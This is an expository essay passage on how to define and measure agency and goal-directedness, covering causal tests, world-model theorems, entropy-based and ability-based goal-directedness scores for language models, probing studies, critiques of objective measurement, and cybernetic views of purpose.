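In the last column, the designers, the training process or the species adapts, rather than the individual device or animal. People who disagree about whether the thermostat adapts may just be looking at different columns.

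### Adapting within a conversation

A language model is a harder case. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and they usually stay the same while people use it. But people can teach it things during a conversation, which is one reason MacDermott and colleagues place language models among the systems that learn from others.

Suppose a model plays the mouse's game in writing. In each round it chooses a side and then reads whether it got the cheese. After 50 rounds, the experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left without saying so, and 20 rounds later the model is choosing left. Its policy changed if "policy" means the way it chooses in a single round, in which case each round was a trial, but not if "policy" means the rule that leads from the whole conversation so far to the next choice.

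The first description would also rule out the living mouse. Leaving chance aside, the mouse's brain on its first day and everything that has happened to it since determine what it does today, so in that sense the mouse has a single fixed rule too. Fixed weights therefore don't show that a language model isn't an agent. The experimenter has to test whether the model's choices change within the conversation, and whether they stop following the cheese once they no longer affect the result.

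A model that passed would count as an agent under this definition only within that conversation. Unless it keeps some record, it starts the next conversation with the same weights and without what it learned.

### A switch and a river

A definition based on adaptation might also count things that plainly have no goals as purposive. Suppose a trolley replaces the mouse, and someone wires its steering to the dial that sets *q*, the probability that the cheese is on the right. The trolley steers right whenever *q* is above 0.5. If someone turns the dial down to 0.1, it steers left, as an informed mouse would.

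The cutting test excludes the trolley. If an attendant carries it to a side chosen by coin toss, its steering has no effect but still follows the dial. The trolley therefore responds to *q*, not to any difference its steering makes.

A river also changes course when the land changes, as when an earthquake raises the ground on the left side of a fork and the water goes right. But the earthquake changes the forces on the water at the fork, not where each branch leads. To test for adaptation, someone could dig a channel far downstream so that the left branch ends in a desert instead of the sea, and the river would still take the left branch.

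A harder case is a dam in the left valley, which forms a lake that backs up to the fork and sends the river to the right. The river seems to respond to a change in where the left branch leads. If pumps remove the water just below the fork, no lake forms and the response disappears, as it should in an agent. But the definition requires the response to disappear under every way of cutting the action off from its effects. Suppose pipes carry all the water into the left valley, whichever branch it takes. The river's course at the fork then makes no difference to where the water ends up, but the lake still rises and turns the river. So the river fails the test, although an experimenter who tried only the pumps would have called it an agent.

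### Two agents counted as one

The procedure can also identify the right decisions but miscount the agents when a person and a robot assistant value the same outcome. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an assistance game, in which the robot doesn't know exactly what the person wants but can see what the person does. The person and the robot each make two choices.

The procedure correctly labels all four choices as decisions. But because they serve a single outcome, it assigns them all to one agent.

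Kenton and colleagues think the causal diagram is correct but the grouping is wrong. They suggest adding a condition about what an agent remembers. The idea is presumably that a single agent that knew its own preferences when it made one choice would still know them when it made the next, whereas the robot never knows the person's preferences directly.

Treating cooperating agents as one is sometimes reasonable. MacDermott and colleagues include football teams among their examples of agents. But someone could bribe the goalkeeper to lose while the other players kept trying to win. A test done while everyone wanted the same result would not reveal that the players' goals could diverge.

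### A table with an answer for every case

Suppose the trolley has a printed table in place of the wire. The table lists the better side for each combination of *q* and the probability *p* that the trolley ends up where it steers. If both probabilities go up in steps of 0.01, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations. Another 10,201 entries cover the same combinations when steering has no effect, and all of these entries are "right". The trolley then passes every test that the mouse passes, including the cutting tests, so it is an agent by the causal definition.

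One could object that the table receives *p* and *q* ready-made, while the mouse has to discover them. A table that worked from experience would need an entry for every possible history. Each trial has eight possible results, because the trolley can steer either way, end up on either side, and find cheese or not. Twenty trials therefore have 8²⁰ possible histories, or about a billion billion. Such a table would be too large to print, but its size doesn't show that it isn't an agent. Excluding it would require a criterion for how a system arrives at its answers, which the causal definition lacks.

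### What successful adaptation requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The model includes which things affect which and with what probabilities.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor has to judge which patients are at risk without first experimenting on them. To do this well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

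The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's choice changes. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a small example whose probabilities also fit a weather forecaster. Suppose it rains on 70% of days with a west wind and on 10% of other days. The forecaster predicts "rain" or "dry" and scores a point for being right. We can see only the predictions, not the percentages.

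We tell the forecaster that, with probability *s*, someone will make the wind blow from the west and let the weather take its course. Otherwise, someone will force the day to be dry. The probability of rain is then 0.7*s*, and the best prediction changes from "dry" to "rain" when

0.7*s* = 0.5, so *s* = 5/7.

An observer who sees the prediction change at 5/7 can recover the 70% by calculating 0.5 ÷ 5/7. Next, we replace the west wind with another wind and the forced dry day with a forced rainy one. The prediction now changes where 0.9*s* = 0.5, at *s* = 5/9, which shows that 90% of days without a west wind are dry. The chance of rain depends on which wind someone sets, so the wind affects the rain. The proof repeats this reasoning for the causes of the wind, then for their causes, until it covers everything that affects the score.

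If the forecaster is slightly worse than the best possible one, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong. Richens and Everitt proved that when the shortfall is small, the error grows in proportion to it. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find approximately optimal policies.

### What the proof assumes

The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, alone and in random mixtures. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to handle fewer changes would reveal only part of the model. In rare cases, a variable affects the spread of the score but not its average. The best policy then never depends on that variable, so the agent's choices can't reveal it.

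The agent also receives a description of each change. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* objects that real agents have to find out about changes through their senses. Providing the description makes the setup less realistic but doesn't weaken the conclusion. As Richens and Everitt point out, adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

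A more serious restriction is that the 2024 theorem applies only when the agent's action doesn't affect the environment in any way that matters to the score. A forecast doesn't change the weather, but a mouse gets cheese by changing its own position, and a thermostat works by changing a room's temperature, so the theorem doesn't apply to the mouse or the thermostat.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents that act on their environment, such as a robot moving around a factory. The method in their earlier workshop paper must be given the probabilities that link the agent's action to its direct effects before it can recover the model. In one of that paper's examples, a controller decides when to water a lawn. The method could recover how likely rain is in each month, but someone would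 have to supply how the sprinkler affects the wetness of the grass. Rewiring the thermostat changes this same link between an action and its direct effects.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Each goal is a series of steps, such as going to one place and then another, or a choice between two such series. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

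An observer can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its choice shows which one it is more likely to achieve. For example, one goal might require the mouse to slip on at most 20 of its next 100 moves, and the other to slip on more than 20. The observer can estimate how slippery the floor is by varying the number 20 and noting where the choice changes.

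Suppose the mouse ends up where it steers with probability 0.75, and its success rate is always at least 90% of the best possible.

| Longest goal (steps) | Largest error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0.06 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

An agent that often fails can still reveal a lot if it can pursue long goals. For goals of 1,001 steps, the error is at most about 0.06 even if the agent's success rate is only 10% of the best possible.

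Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

They also proved that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action need no such model. Even when such an agent acts perfectly, its choices give no useful bounds on any of the probabilities. A thermostat is roughly such an agent. Anyone can give it a new goal by turning its dial, but it compares only the present temperature with the setting.

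The original theorem applied only to environments the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that observe only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a world model.

Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose two gauges in a factory always move together because one drives the other. A robot can plan to reach any reading without knowing which gauge drives the other, but it needs to know this to adapt if someone disconnects them. The causal definition of an agent concerns changes to the environment, so a system that can pursue many goals may still not meet it.

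### A model in the policy or in the mechanism

It is easy to read too much into these results, partly because "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for things as different as video generators and learned simulators. "Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model" objects that the phrase suggests a separate part that the agent consults when deciding, while the 2024 theorem shows only that an observer can reconstruct a model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues likewise say their own result does not show that an agent uses the model to plan.

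An observer could work out the mouse's world from the entries in the printed table, although no part of the table stands for ice or cheese. The theorems set a minimum on how much information an agent must hold to act well in so many different situations. This rules out a device with a single fixed rule, but it doesn't restrict how a successful agent arranges its information.

A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby establishes even less about internal structure. Richens and Everitt note that, strictly, it shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and a regulator that always did the same thing would satisfy that. People often cite the theorem, though, as proof that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.

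An experimenter has to intervene inside a system to find out whether it uses a model. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and altered it, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The same kind of test would distinguish the printed table from a system that stores an estimate of how slippery the floor is. Altering the stored estimate would change how the system steers in many situations at once, while altering one entry in the table would change its answer in only one.

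## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

A mouse that goes toward the cheese four times in five seems to be pursuing it, though less reliably than one that always does. The causal definition of an agent does not distinguish the two as long as both would change direction if the cheese were moved. Lee and McShea's persistence score distinguishes them, but it works only where moving "toward" a goal has a clear meaning. More recent scores apply to any kind of choice and measure either how well a goal predicts a system's behavior or how fully the system uses its abilities to pursue one.

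### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott and colleagues started from Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much predictions improve when we suppose the system pursues a given goal instead of acting at random. A utility function represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

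A utility function predicts nothing until we add an assumption about competence. If we assumed a perfect mouse, a single wrong turn would refute the idea that it wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could reach, and for each level they take the most random rule that reaches it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the rule with the most entropy avoids assuming anything about the behavior beyond how well it serves the goal. For a single choice, such a rule gives option *a* the probability

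*P*(*a*) = exp(*βU*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βU*(*b*)),

where *U*(*a*) is the average utility of option *a* and the sum runs over all the options *b*. The number *β* stands for competence. When *β* is 0, every option is equally likely. As *β* grows, the best option becomes nearly certain, and when *β* is negative the system favors the worse options. With *n* options, the score is

MEG = the maximum over *β* of the average of [log₂ *P*(*a*) − log₂(1/*n*)],

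where the average covers the choices that the system really makes. For a series of decisions, the terms add up, and *U*(*a*) must also allow for what the system may do later.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to *β* = 0.69. The score is

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 0.28 bits.

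| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Score (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 1 |

A mouse that is right nine times in ten gets only about half the score of one that is always right. The mouse in the last row, which never goes toward the cheese, scores as high as one that always does because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

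Multiplying all the utilities by ten does not change the score, because a smaller *β* cancels the change. For the same reason, a mouse on an icy floor that always steers toward the likelier cheese also scores 1 bit, even though it often slips. The maximum for one decision is log₂ *n*, so a choice among four directions can contribute at most 2 bits. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than acting randomly. A longer task gives more opportunity to collect this evidence, so a higher total does not necessarily mean a stronger goal.

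An ordinary thermostat would score close to the maximum for keeping a room near 20 degrees, because turning the heating on below 20 and off above it is close to the best rule in a normal house. Yet the thermostat would not be an agent by the causal definition.

### A good fit in one environment

The thermostat's high score depends on a heater that works normally. The same problem arises for a mouse that cannot tell where the cheese is before it moves. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right, and one mouse has learned this while another turns right from a fixed habit. Both always go right, so both score 1 bit for seeking cheese.

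Suppose someone moves most of the cheese to the left and gives both mice time to find out. The learner changes sides and still scores 1 bit. The habitual mouse also still scores 1 bit, because it keeps turning right, as a mouse that hated cheese would. With the minus sign, its score becomes −1. We can also fit a single value of *β* to a mouse's choices across both periods. The habitual mouse then scores 0, because it goes toward the side more likely to have cheese in one period and away from it in the other.

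| Mouse | Cheese mostly on the right | Cheese mostly on the left | Both periods, bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns where the cheese is | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always turns right | 1 | 1 (or −1 with the sign) | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MacDermott and colleagues call this the main drawback of their measure. The last column allows for an intervention in a very simple case, but they left the general method to future work. They also point out that two nearly identical rules can get very different scores. If the rules differ at the first step, they may lead the system into different parts of the environment, where it faces different choices.

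Their mouse example partly avoids this difficulty because the cheese is visible and is on each side equally often. A mouse that always turned right would score 0 bits there. But a mouse with a fixed rule of walking toward the smell of cheese would score 1 bit, even though it might never stop walking toward a rag that only smelled of cheese.

### Which goal to score

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal can try many utility functions and take the highest score. If we consider only whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three possibilities: it wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. If utility may depend on the system's own actions, the answer becomes trivial, because any fixed rule is optimal under a utility function that rewards exactly what the rule does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is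 toward the text it writes would not be very informative. Conversely, leaving out the variable that matters can make a strongly directed system look aimless.

The method was tested on Cliff World, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent has to get from one top corner to the other while avoiding a cliff along the top edge, and wind sometimes blows it an extra square toward the cliff. One experiment enlarged the target from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version. The scores use natural logarithms, so 1 bit equals about 0.69.

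| Squares in the target | Score for the assigned goal | Score for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the assigned goal fell by about half as the task became easier, because more policies could succeed without being aimed at anything. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the target, so a goal consisting only of those squares predicted its path better than the assigned goal did. In the first row, the best-fitting goal scores lower than the assigned one, probably because the search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

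The score doesn't separate ends from means either. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if the mouse's choice affects its weight next week only through whether it eats the cheese today, the mouse scores at least as high for seeking the cheese as for seeking the weight. They consider this an advantage because an observer doesn't have to look far into the future for signs of a goal. To learn which of the two the mouse wants for its own sake, an observer would still have to cut the link between them, as Kenton and colleagues do.

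### Using the abilities one has

A score of 0.28 bits leaves open why the mouse goes wrong one time in five. It may have a poor nose, or it may not care much about cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by comparing what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Their score is

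GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the average result the system gets, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the average result it would get by using its abilities fully.

The mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, compared with 50% if it moved randomly. Suppose a separate test of smell shows that the mouse can identify the side with the cheese only 80% of the time. Then *R*\* is 0.8 and the mouse scores 1, the maximum. If it can identify the side every time, *R*\* is 1 and it scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

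The hard part is estimating *R*\*. To do this, Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts they could test separately. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks in a simulated world. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of its towers as *R*\*.

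The other tasks were harder to split into parts. In the second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five failed at random and one status message in five included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task added the noisy measurements to these demands. Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

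Everitt and colleagues queried eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. All are now several generations old. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often generated the environment's responses themselves instead of waiting for them.

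Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, output that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan.

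Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to the maximum score. A comment on an internet forum, *GDM paper*, reports scores above 95% for Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 and above 70% for GPT-4. The commenter objects that scores this high leave little room to show whether later models are more goal-directed. This is a fair objection to these tasks but not to the formula, which could be applied to harder ones.

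Long conversations can make language models less accurate, which might explain why they did worse on larger tasks. To check this, the researchers gave the Gemini models the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length was not the full explanation. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks and in a further test of how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its work worse.

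A model with a low score may still have goals. Its developers may have trained it to give short answers and finish quickly, and it may have pursued those aims instead of building the tower as well as it could. Everitt and colleagues accept this and say they measured goal-directedness only toward the goal stated in the instructions. A high score can also mislead, because if a model is careless in the separate tests of its abilities too, the researchers will underestimate those abilities and the model will seem to be using them fully.

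A causal test of agency needs to change what success would bring about, and none of the block tasks did this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment that did. Seven models each wrote pairs of texts, such as essays, grant abstracts or translations from Chinese, under instructions that differed only in the promised consequence of doing well. For example, a model might be told that one text, if good, would save a certain number of lives in one country, and that the other would save lives in a different country. Judges who didn't know the promised consequences then compared the texts to test whether a model wrote better for the outcome it preferred.

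The title claims a gap between preferences and behavior, which would be evidence that the preferences a model expresses do not guide its work. But a conscientious model might try its best whichever outcome its writing leads to, and a model may not treat the promised consequences as real. Letting the model choose between the two jobs would avoid the first problem, because it could then favor one outcome without writing badly for the other.

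### Beliefs inside a language model

A system can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. A mouse that wants cheese will go the wrong way if it has been misled about where the cheese is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether describing language models as having beliefs helps predict their behavior, as MacDermott and colleagues do for goals. The test uses a single number, representing how strongly a model believes something, to try to account for the model's answers to 16 different prompts about a case. For the most capable models, that number separated one kind of answer from another with a score above 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

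*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for beliefs inside a model. The study gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, a complete text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time toward a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes. The model made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

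Arghal and colleagues also varied whether the model needed a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. By Kenton and colleagues' test for means and ends, the key was mostly a means to the goal. On the grids without a door, three-quarters of the model's wrong moves took it closer to the key, but it made few wrong moves, and some would have gone that way by chance. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

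The study used probes to find out how the model represented its surroundings. A probe is a small program trained to work out a fact from the numbers inside a model as it runs. The better of two kinds of probe correctly identified what was in about 70% of the squares. It spread its estimates of the model's and the goal's positions over several neighboring squares, but its best guesses were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. It was much worse at finding walls.

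The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the map that the probe recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. They take this to mean that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is suggestive, but a wrong move on the real grid can easily be right on an inaccurate map by chance, especially on an open floor, where two of the four directions are often equally good. A useful comparison would be with maps blurred at random by the same amount. Overall, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the recovered map did. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions, the recovered maps accounted for more moves than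 the real grid did, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

Another probe predicted the model's next moves from its internal state. Before the model reasoned about what to do, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, it got 66.5%. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe was more accurate using the state from before the reasoning, which also represented the map more clearly. Reasoning apparently added information about the next move at the expense of information about the map and longer sequences of moves.

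A probe can recover information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's internal numbers to match a grid with the goal or the model in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect on its choices. The experiments therefore do not yet show that the recovered map guides the model's moves.

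*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes tests that look for intermediate goals instead of maps. These tests also both read information out of a model and intervene on the model, and another language model judges whether the text that follows fits the intended goal. Even a successful test would cover only a short stretch of behavior. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, examines goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time.

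### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Some of their arguments are technical and concern the measure MacDermott and colleagues proposed.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is 0 when an agent cannot influence the outcome. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every policy has the same average utility, and the most random policy with that utility chooses actions purely by chance, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict what the mouse will do. Rajcic and Søgaard later concluded the opposite, that the definition would count any agent as directed toward anything it cannot influence, because wandering at random serves the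 mouse's goal as well as any other behavior could.

Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this result in a footnote. They reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in the empty grid, so all behavior there is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true, but only because the measure counts none of it as goal-directed. Their example does reveal a different problem, since a mouse searching the empty grid may want cheese very much, like the man looking for a key that is in the river, and still score 0. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean the mouse lacks it. To get evidence, an experimenter would have to put the mouse in a grid where searching sometimes succeeds.

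In another of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the proof covers this case depends on how one formalizes it, since the mouse's choices lead to different positions. MacDermott and colleagues state the proof for cases where no causal path leads from the choice to the utility, and here one might draw such a path through the mouse's position. But the score is 0 with or without that path, because every choice has the same utility. The score can be positive only if utility depends on something the mouse affects, such as how soon it falls in, and that would be a different goal.

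Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger. It may want the cheese now or accept it later. One can always add another condition to a description of a goal, and both versions may fit everything the mouse has done. This is close to Scheffler's objection that behavior can be plastic toward several goals at once. The same problem appears in the Cliff World measurements, where the narrower target fitted the agent's behavior better than the one it had been assigned.

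Experiments can settle many of these questions one at a time. If the mouse ignores a fresh piece of cheese and keeps pursuing the old one, it wants that particular piece. If it is equally happy with bread, "cheese" was too narrow a description of its goal. The list of possible conditions is endless, so the description will always be incomplete, but the parts that have been tested are not a matter of opinion.

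Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other. If they are competing, the best move for one mouse depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. A mouse that runs away from the cheese may have lost the scent or be bluffing. Existing methods for games can handle small cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

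This is a serious practical limit, since people and AI systems usually act among others. There may still be something to measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard raise the possibility that the modeling framework is at fault. An experimenter can reduce the problem by replacing one mouse with a mechanical one that follows a fixed rule. The other mouse then faces an ordinary environment, so the usual score applies. But the result holds only for that opponent, because a mouse that bluffs against one rival may run straight for the cheese against another.

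They argue that looking inside a system does not solve the problem, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights. This is weak evidence about goals in general, because sorting points into two groups is hardly goal-directed behavior, and a task that can't be read from a network's weights might still be readable from its activity. Arghal and colleagues' probes did locate the goal square in a language model's activity, although a model can represent the square's location without having the goal of reaching it.

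They also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow. Someone examining its internal states would then name a different goal than someone observing its surroundings. If the mouse took a yellow sponge offered by an experimenter, that would not settle which goal it had, because one could say either that it mistook the sponge for cheese or that it succeeded in finding something yellow.

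Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these scores can be useful in suitable settings, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them. For AI systems, they recommend realistic simulations with several agents, in which researchers could observe features such as persistence without first deciding what the agents intend. Simulations would help with the problem of interacting agents. But persistence is always toward some goal, so researchers would still have to choose one to measure it against.

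## Whether the verdict depends on the observer

Doubts like those of Rajcic and Søgaard are almost as old as cybernetics. Some researchers who developed the study of control after 1943 came to think that investigators influence their findings a good deal, beginning with their choice of what to count as the system.

### Ashby's pendulum

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes a 40-centimeter pendulum. An experimenter pulls it 30 degrees to one side, lets go and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30, 10 and −24 degrees, so a pendulum at 10 degrees seems to reach −24 degrees a quarter of a second later. To check, the experimenter pulls the pendulum to 10 degrees and lets go. A quarter of a second later, it is at 3 degrees.

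The angle alone does not determine what happens next. In the first run, the pendulum was swinging at about 140 degrees a second when it passed 10 degrees, and in the second it started from rest. Recording the speed and direction of the swing as well would remove the contradiction, but recording the mass of the bob would not.

Ashby concluded that a "system" in science is the list of variables that the experimenter takes into account, not the physical object. A real pendulum has a temperature, a film of moisture, some bacteria and any number of other properties, and nobody could study them all. Much research consists of changing the list until each state of the system always leads to the same next state.

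Investigators choose variables that bear on an interest they already have, and they also choose to require that the system be predictable. Ashby wrote that "it is we who decide" what to accept as machine-like. But he also wrote that only certain sets of facts meet this requirement, and no decision by the experimenter can make a pendulum's angle sufficient by itself to predict its motion.

### Purpose as part of a description

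According to Nahas, some members of the original cybernetics group moved on to "second-order cybernetics", which Margaret Mead and Heinz von Foerster launched in 1968. They wanted to study observers as well as the systems being observed. Gordon Pask, also part of the movement, began from the premise that any theory "starts off with an observer or experimenter" (quoted by von Glasersfeld). Nahas finds that the movement never worked out its own account of purpose. Two Chilean biologists close to von Foerster, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, came nearest to one.

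In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela define a living thing as a system that continually produces its own components, including those that form its boundary. They call this autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell, for example, makes its own membrane. Biologists use the word "teleonomy" for apparent purpose. In the chapter *Dispensability of Teleonomy* (1980), Maturana and Varela conclude that living things are "purposeless systems".

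Maturana and Varela argue that a machine's organization consists of relations between its components and rules for how the components change. Whenever the right conditions occur, the next state follows. A purpose is neither a component nor a rule, so it does not help produce anything. Observers introduce purpose when they think of an early state and a late state together and describe the early one as being for the sake of the late one. Maturana and Varela add that an observer can do this with any process that follows a predictable course. They accept that such talk is useful, because telling people what a machine is for helps them imagine it.

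Maturana and Varela's remark about predictable processes repeats Richard Taylor's complaint about the phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 paper, and it is a fair objection to any criterion that loose. But the rest of their argument would also make solubility depend on the observer. Solubility is neither a component of a sugar lump nor an extra rule that its molecules follow, yet sugar dissolves in water whether or not anyone describes it as soluble. Similarly, the fact that a mouse would change tunnels if its cheese moved is not one of the mouse's parts, but it follows from how those parts work. Their argument does refute the idea that a purpose is an additional cause operating alongside the parts.

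They also write that if a machine's output affects its input by way of the environment, the feedback belongs to a larger machine that includes the environment. A thermostat on a workbench contains a thermometer and a switch but no feedback loop. The loop exists only in the thermostat, the furnace and the room together, so even the feedback criterion requires somebody to decide where the system ends.

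Maturana and Varela hold that a living thing, such as a cell, determines its own boundary by producing it, whereas an observer has to specify what counts as input and output for a machine such as a car. Nahas objects that it is unclear how they can separate the cell from our descriptions of it, since their account of the cell is also a description.

Varela later changed his mind about purpose. After reading Jonas, he and Andreas Weber argued in an article published in 2002, after Varela's death, that living things do have purposes and that we know this from our own experience of having them. Nahas notes that the theory of how living things produce themselves stayed the same, but Varela had changed his view of what could count as evidence.

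### Different variables, different agents

The causal definition of an agent also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues write that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent". If a model leaves out something an agent values but includes that thing's direct causes, their procedure will label those causes as what the agent values.

Suppose a second experimenter studies the mouse on the icy squares without knowing about the cheese, which is on the right nine times in ten. Her model includes only the side the mouse steers toward and its position, the side where it ends up. She finds that the mouse steers right when it usually ends up where it steers, and left when it usually slips to the opposite side. The mouse's rule therefore depends on how steering affects position. Position has no further effects in her model, so there are none to cut, and the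 procedure labels position a utility. She concludes that the mouse wants to be on the right. When the model included the cheese, the same procedure showed that position was only a means.

She has followed the procedure correctly, but her result may not last. If someone moves most of the cheese to the left, the mouse will learn to steer left, although nothing has changed in her model. As with the pendulum at 10 degrees, the same state now leads to two different results, so she can infer that a variable is missing. If the cheese never moves, she will have no such evidence, because wanting to be on the right and wanting the cheese predict the same behavior in everything she tries.

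Extending the model to include the calories that cheese provides, and the winter fat that the calories provide, does not always move the goal again. Whether it does depends on the mouse. An experimenter could test this by substituting cheese without calories and waiting long enough for the mouse to learn the difference. If the mouse's steering still follows the cheese, then cheese keeps its label as something the mouse values for its own sake. If the mouse loses interest, it was after something that the cheese used to provide.

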